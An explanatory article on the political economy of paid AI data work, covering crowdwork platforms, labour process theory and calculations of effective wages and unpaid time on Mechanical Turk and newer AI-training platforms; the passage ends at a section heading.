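# The political economy of data work: profit, surveillance and the politics of platform design

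## What data work is and how platforms organise it

Data work is the paid human labour of producing, labelling, ranking and checking the data that companies use to build and run AI systems. Data workers outline pedestrians in traffic images, transcribe recordings, write model answers for chatbots and judge the quality of chatbots' replies. Much of this is crowdwork, in which a company splits a job into small tasks and offers them online to a large pool of people, usually self-employed, who take them one at a time. Amazon opened the pioneering crowdwork marketplace, Mechanical Turk, in 2005 and closed it in September 2026, after newer firms had taken much of its business. Researchers and workers' advocates criticise crowdwork in terms of political economy, the study of how ownership and power shape who produces what and who gets the proceeds. The companies and some economists reply that it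 provides flexible income to people who want it.

### One task, from order to payment

After training a model on a huge amount of unlabelled text, an AI developer can use people's judgements to improve its chatbot's answers. According to *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, the developer collects prompts, responses and human rankings of those responses, then retrains the model using the rankings. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

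The developer sends the order to a platform, which splits it into tasks. In each task, the worker reads one prompt and two answers, then chooses the better answer. The worker may never learn who the client is. Privacy International recounts a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found that Kenyan workers were labelling data for projects with names like "Crab Generation" and "Pillbox Bratwurst" without knowing what they were training.

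According to the World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?*, workers open an account, sometimes pass a test on sample tasks, and search for a suitable task. When a worker claims the ranking task, some platforms start a timer and return the task to the common pool if time runs out. The worker reads both answers, weighs them for accuracy, tone and possible harm, picks one and submits the choice.

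On an open marketplace, the client who posted the task, known as the requester, then checks the result and can approve or reject it. The platform passes on the payment for approved work, minus a fee charged to the requester, the worker or both, but the worker gets nothing for rejected work. Requesters on Mechanical Turk had 30 days to decide, and Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that work they had not reviewed by then counted as approved.

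When workers are paid varies between platforms and countries. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, reported in August 2026 that American platforms generally pay on submission, while Chinese ones often pay only once the work has met a preset standard. Mechanical Turk was an American exception, because under an older version of Amazon's terms for requesters, workers received the money for prepaid tasks only after approval.

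### Preparing, checking and standing in

*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) sorts data work into three kinds by its role in AI production. Some workers prepare training data, for instance by marking each pedestrian and bicycle in a traffic image. Others check the output of a system already in use. A third group does the job in place of an algorithm where automation is hard, such as deciding whether a social media post is offensive or merely rude. Jeff Bezos was referring to this third kind, or something close to it, when he called Mechanical Turk "artificial artificial intelligence". The ranking task above belongs to the first two kinds, because the worker checks an output and the judgement becomes training data.

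Preparation has changed most in the past two years. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya who lost work in content marketing to AI and then joined Mercor, an American training-data company. She found several hundred people inventing questions that a user might ask, writing the ideal answer to each, and listing detailed criteria for what made it ideal, with a single task taking hours. AI companies pay professionals to write these criteria because a computer can test code by running it but has no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement.

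AI labs buy data work, and so do banks, insurers, healthcare providers and government agencies, including defence agencies, according to Melbourne Law School's *An AI job boom?* (2026).

### Marketplaces, closed platforms and outsourcing firms

An open marketplace lets any approved client post tasks and any approved worker browse them. Amazon advertised Mechanical Turk to programmers as "Human intelligence through an API" (an API lets one program call on another). Clickworker and Microworkers work similarly. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes such global platforms as the usual way into data work, with workers signing up as independent "work providers".

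Amazon has closed Mechanical Turk. It stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026, announced the closure in late August and shut the site on 30 September. Requesters could approve or reject finished tasks until 30 October, after which Amazon approved the remainder automatically, and workers had until 30 November to update their payment settings. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) notes that Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment". The platform was already in decline. Rivals such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific had taken workers away, and a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland had found that up to 46% of the platform's workers were using AI models to do their tasks. Amazon did not disclose how many people the closure affected, and the figure in its documentation, more than 500,000 workers, was not recent.

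Some workers made their living on Mechanical Turk. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes turning to the site in 2015, when illness meant working from home, and relying on it as a full-time job. Amazon and its supporters have long maintained that they never intended it to be one.

The newer AI-training platforms are closed, meaning that people apply and the company decides who gets in and which project they join. Katya's entry to Mercor involved a video interview with an AI called Melvin, a contract, a background check and the installation of monitoring software. Her managers referred to the buyer only as "the client". Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, also matches applicants to projects. *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (Oxford Economics, 2025) describes Scale as collecting the labelled data and providing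 it to AI developers as a product. Scale's customers can buy data without knowing who made it, whereas requesters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk dealt directly with workers.

Outsourcing firms are older than either. They hire staff, often in offices, and sell the staff's output to other companies. In Madagascar, Casilli and colleagues found that businesses that already ran call centres and typed in records for French clients had added data work to their services. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study by the Aapti Institute for Germany's development agency, lists Sama in Kenya and Uganda and CloudFactory in Nepal among the firms that specialise in AI data. Their workers have colleagues in the same room and clearer channels of communication, but they also have team leaders, quality auditors and client-facing supervisors above them. Their jobs can be insecure too. GIZ reports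 that employers in Kenya have set contracts to expire just before workers would qualify for regular benefits.

Many arrangements fall between these types. Microsoft runs an internal task platform, the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), and leaves recruitment to outside vendors. Uber now offers its American drivers small digital tasks between rides, and in September 2025 it began a similar pilot in 12 Indian cities.

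### What self-employed status means

*Digital Labor* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025), a review of 143 research papers, defines a crowdworker as someone who performs tasks through a platform, often without an employment relationship with either the platform or the client. Employees, who sell their time and work under an employer's direction, usually have a minimum wage, some protection against dismissal and a claim to social insurance, while self-employed people, who sell a result, generally do not. GIZ's South Asian experts regard classifying crowdworkers as self-employed as a misclassification, because it removes those protections from people who have little say over the terms of their work.

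Amazon's terms stated that it was not a party to dealings between workers and requesters and so had no responsibility for resolving their disputes. Yet Amazon could still suspend workers. In May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation*, hundreds of American workers were suspended because of a suspected fault in Amazon's payment system and could take no new tasks while suspended.

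### How many data workers there are

Nobody has a reliable count of data workers. The largest estimate in circulation is the World Bank's figure of 156.4 million microworkers. The Bank's researchers surveyed people online in 17 countries in 2022, then used internet traffic to extend the results to the rest of the world. They counted small online tasks of any sort as microwork, including image labelling but also liking posts for a marketing campaign, answering polls and solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

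The estimate is also a share, about 36%, of a larger and less certain number. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, where it comes from, puts the number of online gig workers at up to 435 million, including people who spend less than ten hours a week on gig work and earn less than a quarter of their income from it. A second method, based on platform websites and their traffic, gave 154 million but left out China. The Bank's figure for microworkers alone therefore exceeds its lower estimate for all online gig workers. Applying the same 36% to the 132.5 million people whom the Bank classes as main gig workers gives around 48 million microworkers. Even that is probably too high, since the typical microworker in the Bank's platform survey put in under ten hours a week.

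Casilli and colleagues point out that counts of registered users on the well-known platforms can also be too low, because they miss data workers whom vendors recruit privately. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) set out to chart the continent's outsourcing organisations because its authors knew of no earlier overview based on workers' own accounts.

Estimates for narrower groups are more precise, but they come from interested parties. Oxford Economics estimated that about 200,000 people in the United States earned money from data annotation in 2024, in addition to 9,000 full-time jobs. It extrapolated from Scale AI's own data, and The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators* (2025) notes that it compiled the report on Scale's behalf. Mercor says that some 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. GIZ puts the worldwide total in the "millions",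 and the evidence does not support a much more exact figure.

Who does data work varies greatly from place to place. On the platform the World Bank surveyed, 55% of workers were men, about two thirds had a bachelor's degree, and by 2023 some 84% of users lived in low- and middle-income countries. The survey was in English and went out as a paid task, so it missed anyone who did not read English or did not take the task. Casilli and colleagues surveyed workers in Spanish and Portuguese and found quite different workforces in neighbouring Venezuela and Brazil. Two thirds of the Venezuelan respondents were men, and three quarters lived mainly off platform work. Almost two thirds of the Brazilians were women, and only about a third had no other income.

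American data workers have a different profile. Among 914 Outlier workers whom Oxford Economics surveyed, 58% were women, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree and the median age was between 35 and 44. The headline finding was that 94% had some other professional or educational activity, but that includes full-time parents, retired people and the 16% who did only other freelance work and were looking for a job. Half had a job or a business elsewhere. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) adds laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees who cannot find a job, which suggests that well-paid data work also draws on people with few alternatives.

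### What a political-economy account asks

Political economy starts with who owns the platform and the data, who decides the rules, who gains from the result, and who bears the loss when something goes wrong. An economist might instead ask whether the platform matches tasks to workers quickly and at low cost, and whether both sides benefit. A personnel manager might ask whether supervisors treat people decently.

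Data work can be insecure even when workers like it and think it pays well. Katya enjoyed her project at Mercor and said it felt like having a real job, but it was paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor could stop the project at once because the contract put the risk of a cancelled order on her. This could have happened even on an efficient platform with a kind manager. A Venezuelan worker bears a similar risk when a power cut spoils a task and the client refuses to pay for it.

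GIZ likewise says that workers produce the data, while technology firms own it and the models they build from it. Oxford Economics calculates that the industry added $5.7 billion to American GDP in 2024 and reports that 91% of surveyed workers took up the work for its flexibility. Both accounts can be true, since a Venezuelan engineer may earn more from labelling images than from any local job and still have no say in the price or the rules. The disagreement is over what to compare the arrangement with. The World Bank compares it with the jobs on offer nearby and sees inclusion. Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, sees the old risks of informal labour returning in a new form, and doubts that a balance struck between businesses, platforms and governments will be enough. Workers do not necessarily object to the job itself. The African data workers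 in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* contest their conditions and want recognition for their skill.

Critics make three claims in response to these questions. The first is that the drive for profit shapes how companies pay for data work and where they place it, since a firm's surplus comes from the value workers add beyond their pay. The second is that platforms record, time and rate workers to control them as well as to check quality. The third is that the design of labour-mediating technology, the software that stands between those who buy work and those who do it, determines what power workers have, because designers choose whether workers can see who the client is, contest a rejection or talk to one another.

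## Labour process theory and the need for control

The claims about profit and control both go back to Karl Marx's 1867 argument about what an employer gets in return for a wage. Since the 1970s, sociologists and economists have developed this argument into labour process theory, which studies how employers get work out of the people they hire.

### What an employer buys

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx distinguished labour power, the mental and physical abilities that a person uses to produce anything useful, from labour, the use of those abilities. He wrote that a capacity for work is not work, just as a capacity for digestion is not digestion. Someone who signs on for an eight-hour day has sold eight hours of labour power. How much labour the employer then gets depends on how fast and how carefully that person works.

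In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman contrasted buying labour with an employer's other purchases. A factory owner can calculate in advance what a machine or a load of materials will contribute to each product. Labour's contribution is less predictable, because the owner has bought only "the power to labor over an agreed period of time". What workers produce in that time depends on their state of mind, their past, the equipment and the supervision. It also depends on whom the work benefits, because people with no stake in the product have little reason to do more than they must. Braverman concluded that the employer has to take control of the work away from the workers.

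Marx assumed that employers pay the full value of labour power, meaning what workers need to live at the standard customary in their country, raise children and learn their trade. Employers can still make a profit because people can produce more in a day than they need to live on for a day.

Suppose a firm pays a worker $40 for eight hours of labelling images. After subtracting materials and wear on equipment, the day's work adds $64 of value, or $8 an hour. The worker has covered the wage after five hours. In the other three, the worker adds $24 that the firm keeps. Marx called the five hours necessary labour, the three hours surplus labour and the $24 surplus value. The rate of surplus value is surplus value (s) divided by wages (v):

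s/v = $24/$40 = 60%

Three surplus hours over five necessary hours gives the same figure.

The firm's rate of profit differs from the rate of surplus value because it also counts spending on materials and equipment. If those cost $60 that day, the firm spent $100 in total and made 24%. Marx left them out of the rate of surplus value because, in his theory, they only pass their own value on to the product. The firm's owner may not keep the full $24, since rent and interest also come out of it.

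The firm can increase the surplus by lengthening the working day. Ten hours for the same $40 wage would add $80 in value and raise the rate to 100%. The firm can also speed up the work. If the worker fits nine hours' worth of labelling into eight, the surplus rises to $32 and the rate to 80%. The surplus can also grow when living costs fall across the economy, because wages can then fall too and fewer hours cover the wage. The first two methods depend on how long and how hard this particular person works, so the firm has a financial reason to control the work even if its managers don't like giving orders.

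### Four accounts of managerial control

Braverman argued that employers gain control mainly through deskilling, in which managers break a skilled job into simple steps so that cheaper and more replaceable people can do most of them. If only one hour of a five-hour job needs a specialist who charges $50 an hour, hiring the specialist for the whole job costs $250. Hiring the specialist for that one hour and someone else at $5 an hour for the other four costs $70.

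Dividing a job also means that managers plan the work while workers carry out steps whose purpose they may not know. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. His model was Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed workers' movements and prescribed a method for each. The Next Layer's review of Braverman's book, *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, quotes his view that hand and brain become "not just separated, but divided and hostile".

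Ettlinger (2017), in *Paradoxes, problems and potentialities of online work platforms*, calls the splitting of one job into thousands of microtasks an extreme form of Taylor's approach. The description fits a worker who ranks two chatbot answers but does not write the questions, set the standard for a good answer or see how the developer uses the ranking. It fits Mercor's professionals less well, because they write the standards themselves.

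Later writers answered Braverman's question differently. Qin and Cheon (2026) trace the main steps in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*. The economist Andrew Friedman argued that close supervision provokes resistance, so managers have two strategies. Direct control relies on coercion and leaves workers little discretion. Responsible autonomy gives them some leeway in the hope that they will use it to benefit the firm.

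For *Reversed Solutionism*, Heiland (2019) opened accounts on four crowdwork platforms in 2018, did the tasks, and found elements of both direct control and responsible autonomy. On Mechanical Turk, Heiland marked half the pictures in a task, let the 30-minute limit run out, and lost the finished work and all the pay. Yet workers could choose when to log on and which tasks to take. Heiland compares the competition for good ratings and better tasks to responsible autonomy, except that workers behave responsibly because they fear for their status rather than because they identify with the platform. Friedman had in mind managers who win workers over, but a platform with plenty of applicants has much less need to do that.

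Another economist, Richard Edwards, split control into directing work, evaluating it and disciplining those who do it badly. Under what he called simple control, an owner or foreman does all this in person, often arbitrarily. Technical control builds the pace and order of work into machinery, as on an assembly line. Bureaucratic control relies on written rules, job grades and promotion ladders.

Edwards associated these forms with firms of different sizes and periods, but Mechanical Turk combined them. The task page and its timer controlled the work. Requesters could hide tasks from anyone whose approval rating was too low, usually below 95%. They could also reject work without giving a reason, as a foreman might. Heiland went unpaid for two tasks, one because the answer differed from those of two other workers, and the other because a requester rejected it and would not explain why. A good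 rating led only to better-paid tasks, not to the career that Edwards's bureaucratic firms offered in return for obedience.

None of this explains why people often work hard willingly. The sociologist Michael Burawoy, who took a job in a machine shop near Chicago, found the machinists absorbed in a game they called "making out", which meant beating the piece-rate quota. Winning brought a bonus and colleagues' respect, and made the shift go faster. Burawoy argued that by playing, the machinists also consented to the rules under which the company took its surplus. Qin and Cheon see the same process in the badges and rankings of gig platforms.

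Burawoy's machinists, however, still received a minimum wage when they missed the quota, whereas a crowdworker who loses the game may get nothing. Ettlinger notes that some researchers have described American crowdwork as entertaining or even addictive, but that many workers, perhaps most, join for the money. One, an accounting graduate who could find no other job, worked 60 hours or more a week on Mechanical Turk for $150 to $200, and said it was the difference between paying the rent and living in a tent. Financial need probably explains this worker's consent better than the appeal of the game does.

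### Piece rates and the missing foreman

The firm in the earlier example could pay by the image instead of by the day. If an average worker labels 160 images in eight hours, a piece rate of 25 cents comes to the same $40. Each image adds 40 cents of value, of which the firm keeps 15. Marx used a similar calculation, with 24 pieces in a 12-hour day, to show that a piece rate is an hourly wage in another form, because employers base the rate on what an average worker produces in an hour.

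The two forms differ when someone works slowly. Suppose the worker has a bad day and labels only 120 images.

| Method of pay | Images labelled | Worker earns | Firm keeps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Day wage | 160 | $40 | $24 |
| Day wage | 120 | $40 | $8 |
| Piece rate | 160 | $40 | $24 |
| Piece rate | 120 | $30 | $18 |

The firm bears the whole $16 loss under the day wage, but the worker bears $10 of it under the piece rate. The firm can recover its $6 by passing the other 40 images to another worker, as a platform does when it returns unfinished tasks to the common pool. The worker can make up the $10 only by labelling for another two hours and 40 minutes at the same slow pace.

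Piece wages also shift the cost of waiting onto workers. Marx cites an 1865 complaint that printing workshops took on more people than they had work for, because the idle workers bore the cost of the lost time. A platform can likewise admit many more people than it has tasks for. It also saves on premises because, as Ettlinger points out, crowdworkers find their own place to work.

Workers on piece rates earn more by working faster and longer, so supervision, in Marx's words, "becomes in great part superfluous". He added that piece pay gives workers a greater sense of independence while setting them in competition with one another. Supervision also varied with the form of pay on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Heiland found that it offered clients detailed activity records for jobs paid by the hour, while freelancers set their own pace on fixed-price jobs.

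Quality is harder to control. At 25 cents an image, a worker who guesses and goes twice as fast earns twice as much if nobody notices. Buyers are also tempted to find fault with good work to avoid paying for it, which is why Marx called piece wages "the most fruitful source of reductions of wages and capitalistic cheating". Unlike a foreman, who can watch how someone works, a requester may see only the answer, and the ranking task may have no correct answer to compare it with.

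Platforms have replaced the foreman with tests, comparisons and records. Figure Eight, a data-labelling platform in Heiland's study, started jobs with a quiz and excluded anyone whose accuracy fell below a set level. Figure Eight and Mechanical Turk could also give the same task to three people and automatically mark the odd answer out as wrong. This is cheap, but a worker who is right when the other two are wrong is not paid. Poor ratings also limit the work a person can get later. After deliberately doing six Figure Eight jobs badly, Heiland found it almost impossible to get acceptable tasks there.

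The law gives platforms another reason to prefer software to supervisors. In *The Limits of Algorithmic Management*, Woodcock (2021) argues that companies which classify workers as self-employed cannot openly give them orders without risking a court ruling that the company is their employer, so they set targets, send nudges and remove workers who fall short. Woodcock's evidence comes from couriers for the delivery company Deliveroo, whose trips have clear start and end points. Careful judgement is much harder to measure than a courier's trip, so platforms for data work rely more on comparing answers.

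### Conflict without the labour theory of value

Most economists reject the theory behind the calculation of surplus value. Marx held that a product's value depends on the labour time society needs to produce it, so only labour adds new value. Modern economists explain prices by what buyers will pay for one more unit and what it costs to supply. On their view, the $24 may be a return on the firm's equipment, its owners' risk or a well-designed platform, and the calculation does not prove that the worker created it. Marx's theory also has an internal problem, because prices cannot stay in proportion to labour time if competition evens out profit rates between industries that use very different amounts of machinery per worker.

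The American economist John Roemer added an objection in *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982). The same bookkeeping works with steel, or with any other good the whole economy needs as an input. If we measure every product by the steel that goes into it, steel also turns out to be "exploited" in a profitable economy. Finding a surplus over labour therefore does not show that labour is the special source of profit.

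Braverman answered that economists can ignore the labour theory of value because they study prices, whereas the theory concerns relations between people. This concedes a good deal, because the 60% still describes how a firm divides value added between wages and everything else but is no longer evidence of who produced that value.

Roemer showed one way the critique can do without it, though. He defined a group of workers as exploited if its members would be better off leaving the economy with an equal share of its productive property, and the people they left behind would be worse off. Data workers who could leave with a share of the platforms, computers and models would very probably pass this test. But Roemer also showed that this kind of exploitation can arise when workers have no boss and pay interest on borrowed equipment. His theory supports the complaint about who gets the profit,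 but it gives no particular reason for anyone to control the work.

Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, also American economists, gave that reason in *Contested Exchange* (1990). A contract can fix the hours and the pay, but no court can enforce an agreement to think hard, so the employer has to do so by checking the work, paying somewhat more than the worker could get elsewhere and threatening to end the arrangement. Conflict over effort arises because the contract is incomplete, whatever determines prices and whether or not the employer has monopsony power, meaning the power to pay less without losing many workers.

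This account suits crowdwork, because a contract cannot specify how carefully a worker ranks two answers. It also helps explain ratings. A worker loses little when one 25-cent task is rejected, but much more if the rejection damages a record that took thousands of tasks to build and usually has no value on another platform. Ratings can therefore give workers something to lose, as higher pay does in Bowles and Gintis's model. Many mainstream economists accept most of this mechanism and see it as a sensible way to secure quality. Bowles and Gintis call it power, because an employer with other applicants waiting can impose a serious loss on a worker who cannot do the same in return.

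### Braverman and resistance

Critics have also charged Braverman with treating workers as passive, and they have a strong case on this point. He said in his introduction that he would leave aside workers' consciousness and organisation, which explains the gap but does not fill it. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes that he also used the introduction to answer the accusation that he was nostalgic for craft work. *Defending Marx and Braverman*, an essay on the book's legacy, attributes his declining influence to the retreat from class politics that followed events such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. But Friedman, Edwards and Burawoy, who shared much of his outlook, had all published their revisions by 1979, more than a decade before that collapse.

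Crowdworkers do resist control. Studies that Qin and Cheon reviewed found people on Mechanical Turk warning one another about bad clients and choosing tasks to reduce the risk of rejection. Avoiding a bad client, however, does not change the price or the rules. On Upwork, Heiland persuaded a client to record one hour for a two-hour job at the same total price, which doubled the apparent hourly rate and improved Heiland's bargaining position for later work. Both Heiland and Woodcock warn that critics who describe algorithms as all-powerful repeat the companies' own marketing. Heiland adds that Taylor's system was rarely put into practice in its pure form.

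### Whether platforms buy labour power at all

A different objection is that the theory may not apply to platforms. A requester pays for a labelled image, not for a period of the worker's time, and the worker is free to stop after one task. The requester might therefore be like someone who buys a table from a carpenter, where no labour power is sold. Marx quotes an early version of this idea from John Watts, who wrote in 1865 that piece-workers were "in fact their own masters" even while using their employer's capital.

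Marx replied that employers used both forms of pay for the same work. Printers in London usually worked by the piece and printers in the country by the day, and some London saddlers paid their French workers by the piece and their English ones by time. The form of payment could not have turned one group into independent traders. This is a good reply to Watts but an incomplete one for platforms, because Marx was describing people in workshops whom a master could dismiss for producing too little, whereas some people who charge by the piece, including some carpenters, are independent.

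Who controls the work and who owns the result also help to settle the matter. According to Marx, when an employer buys labour power, the worker works under the employer's control and the employer owns the product from the start. On Mechanical Turk, the requester set the price, the time limit and the form of the answer. A buyer who refuses to pay for finished goods cannot normally keep them, but Heiland reports that requesters kept work even after rejecting it and refusing to pay.

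For Marx, people sell their labour power when they lack the means to make and sell goods of their own. A crowdworker usually has a computer but not the images, the clients or the software that connects them. An individual label is also worth very little outside its dataset.

By these standards, microtask workers look much more like sellers of labour power than carpenters, although no one pays them by the hour. Staff at outsourcing firms such as Sama clearly sell labour power. Designers on Jovoto, the fourth platform in Heiland's study, are closer to independent sellers, since the platform did not directly control how they worked. Bowles and Gintis's argument still holds where it is unclear whether workers are selling labour power, because a buyer of finished tasks also has to worry about whether the work is done carefully, which no contract can guarantee.

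### What computing researchers have missed

Researchers in human-computer interaction, which studies how people use software and helps to design it, have written a great deal about crowdwork. Qin and Cheon argue that the field has largely neglected labour process theory. They searched the titles and abstracts of its main journals and conferences up to November 2025 and kept 313 papers on labour. Many of these papers describe what workers experience and then propose a tool, but few explain what causes that experience.

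Qin and Cheon give wage theft as an example. A designer who listens to workers may build an app that records unpaid hours. Qin and Cheon do not object to the app, but they would first ask how splitting work into fragments and redrawing the boundaries of working time made the theft possible. They make a similar point about software for selecting and managing crowdworkers. It may run smoothly and raise output, so a researcher who measures only productivity will count it as a success, even if it also makes each worker easier to replace.

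They trace the neglect to the field's interest in work practice, meaning how people coordinate tasks with one another. That approach produces good descriptions of cooperation between colleagues but little insight into the relation between workers and those who profit from them. The field gave this relation more attention in the 1970s and 1980s, when Scandinavian researchers designed workplace systems with trade unions.

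Qin and Cheon base this criticism on judgement rather than measurement. They call their review illustrative, only one of them read and coded the papers, and they do not count how many of the 313 papers use labour process theory. They also discuss several papers that do explain how control works, including one that draws directly on the theory. But the distinction between recording a harm and explaining it is sound, and it applies to much of the research on data work.

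They also acknowledge a weakness in the theory: it has concentrated on the workplace and paid less attention to the markets around it, where a large supply of workers can hold down pay regardless of how a platform organises the task.

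## How pay is set and how much time goes unpaid

On Mechanical Turk, requesters set a price for each task, which workers could accept or decline. Many of the newer AI-training platforms instead advertise an hourly rate for each project. Workers cannot tell from either figure how much they will earn per hour at the computer, because both leave out unpaid time.

### From the advertised rate to the effective wage

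Suppose a task pays $0.50 and takes three minutes. A worker who did nothing else could finish 20 of them in an hour and earn $10. But the worker also spends two minutes per task searching for the next one and waiting for pages to load. At five minutes a task, only 12 fit into an hour, and earnings fall to $6. If requesters reject one task in ten, the average payment drops to 45 cents and the worker makes $5.40. This is the effective hourly wage:

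effective wage = 60 × price × share approved ÷ (paid minutes + unpaid minutes)

Training lowers hourly pay further. If a worker spends an hour on an unpaid qualifying test and then gets nine hours of work from the project, the $48.60 in earnings is spread over ten hours, which comes to $4.86 an hour.

| What the calculation includes | Average pay per task | Hourly wage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time on the task only | $0.50 | $10.00 |
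| Searching and waiting | $0.50 | $6.00 |
| Rejected tasks | $0.45 | $5.40 |
| One hour of training for every nine of work | $0.45 | $4.86 |

The effect on hourly pay depends heavily on the length of the project. If the tasks ran out after one hour instead of nine, the same test would halve the wage to $2.70. A platform that trains workers for projects the client then cancels passes the cost of that training on to the workers.

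### What people earned on Mechanical Turk

The best record of actual earnings comes from a browser plugin that Mechanical Turk workers installed to see which tasks paid well by the hour. It logged when a worker accepted a task and when the worker submitted it or returned it unfinished. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used logs from 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. About 4% of the workers (111) earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

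Most of the unpaid time went to tasks that workers returned unfinished. Workers returned about 13% of tasks, and these took 45,778 of the 143,981 hours in the log, nearly a third. The plugin did not record why workers returned them. Poor instructions or a broken page may have stopped some people from finishing, while others may have disliked the task.

Rejection cost workers much less. Hara and colleagues knew the outcome of about 30% of the tasks, and requesters had rejected only 0.6% of those. At that rate, the worker in the example would earn $5.96 an hour before training, not $5.40. But some workers probably returned tasks to protect their approval ratings, and if so, the risk of rejection also caused some of the unpaid hours spent on returned work.

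The figure for returned tasks is probably too high, though. Half of these tasks lasted less than 29 seconds, but the average was over six minutes, so a few very long ones make up most of the total. Workers may have left some of these open while doing something else. Many workers also accepted several tasks at once to keep others from taking them, so the log recorded the same minutes more than once. When Hara and colleagues counted overlapping time only once, the total for all tasks fell from about 144,000 hours to about 98,000.

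Hara and colleagues probably underestimated the time workers spend searching for tasks. They counted a gap between tasks as work if it was shorter than a minute and as a break if it was longer. The gaps counted as work came to 4,603 hours, less than 5% of working time, but ten minutes spent refreshing the task list would have counted as a break. All three of their methods for calculating the median hourly wage left out these longer searches, and the results ranged from $1.77 to $2.11. Toxtli and colleagues built a plugin to measure unpaid work. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) reports that they found Mechanical Turk workers spent nearly a third of their time on unpaid work.

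Earnings were low partly because of unpaid time, but also because lower-paying requesters posted far more tasks. The average requester paid $11.58 for an hour of completed work, and the median requester paid $4.57. Evaluating videos typically paid $10.30 an hour, while transcribing data, which was much more common, paid $1.24. Workers could not easily use a task's price to avoid low hourly pay, because a 50-cent task might take one minute or fifteen. Price explained only 18% of the variation in hourly pay.

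The workers in the log had chosen to install the plugin, and Hara and colleagues acknowledge that the most experienced workers on the site may not have installed it. Those workers could have earned more, but it is hard to believe that they earned enough to bring the typical wage anywhere near $7.25.

### Unpaid hours on the newer platforms

Hourly pay should remove some of this unpaid time, since the company pays when a task takes longer than expected. But companies often limit how much time they will pay for.

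AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the most detailed account of data work in the United States. AWU-CWA is a union for staff and contractors of Google's parent company, and TechEquity is a campaign group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Most were employees of outsourcing firms, and about a fifth were independent contractors. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year.

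Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for this time. For someone working median hours at the median wage, three unpaid hours a week would reduce the effective wage to $13.59, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. Both are well above what people earned on Mechanical Turk and above the federal minimum wage, although some states set a higher minimum.

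Contractors reported a higher median rate than part-time employees, about $21 compared with $14.60, but they also did more unpaid work. About 56% of contractors were not paid for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Just over half of all respondents took unpaid qualifying tests, and one who had worked for Outlier pointed out that a person could pass a test and still get no work.

Time limits also reduce hourly pay. A worker at Telus, an outsourcing firm, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might be three hours long. If the check took ten minutes, Telus paid for five, so the worker earned half the advertised hourly rate. On one Outlier project, workers had two hours to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving and earned nothing if they failed.

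AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. Only 22 respondents said they had ever worked out their effective pay, including waiting time, and about 16 of those believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period. People who suspect they are underpaid are more likely to do the calculation, so these answers are weak evidence about everyone else. The figures for waiting and training are more useful because nearly every respondent could answer those questions from experience.

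Outlier's contractors report lower effective rates. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on two reporters' interviews with more than 50 people who worked for Outlier or its competitors. One of them, a British student called John, signed up in December 2024 for $15 an hour, slightly above the minimum wage. Over three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. His pay would have been $540, or $11.25 an hour over the full 48 hours. He also spent two hours preparing for a project that never started.

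Other workers put their effective pay at around $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These are individuals' rough estimates, and nobody knows how typical they are. An Indian worker worked about 15 hours over three days and earned between $20 and $30, but Outlier then emailed to say it had suspended the account for a breach of its policy, and it paid none of the money. The company replied to AlgorithmWatch's general accusation of wage theft but did not answer its specific questions.

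AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them (34%) unpaid. That share is close to Toxtli and colleagues' result for Mechanical Turk and somewhat more than John's 25%, though the methods and kinds of work differ, so the resemblance may be partly chance. Still, it would be wise to take a quarter to a third off an advertised rate before comparing it with an ordinary wage, which would reduce a $15 rate to between $10 and $11.25.

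Even advertised rates vary widely. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Among roles open to American residents, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, hourly rates ran from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Part of this gap must come from differences in seniority, since the category is broad enough to include both doctors and bankers.

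### Monopsony power

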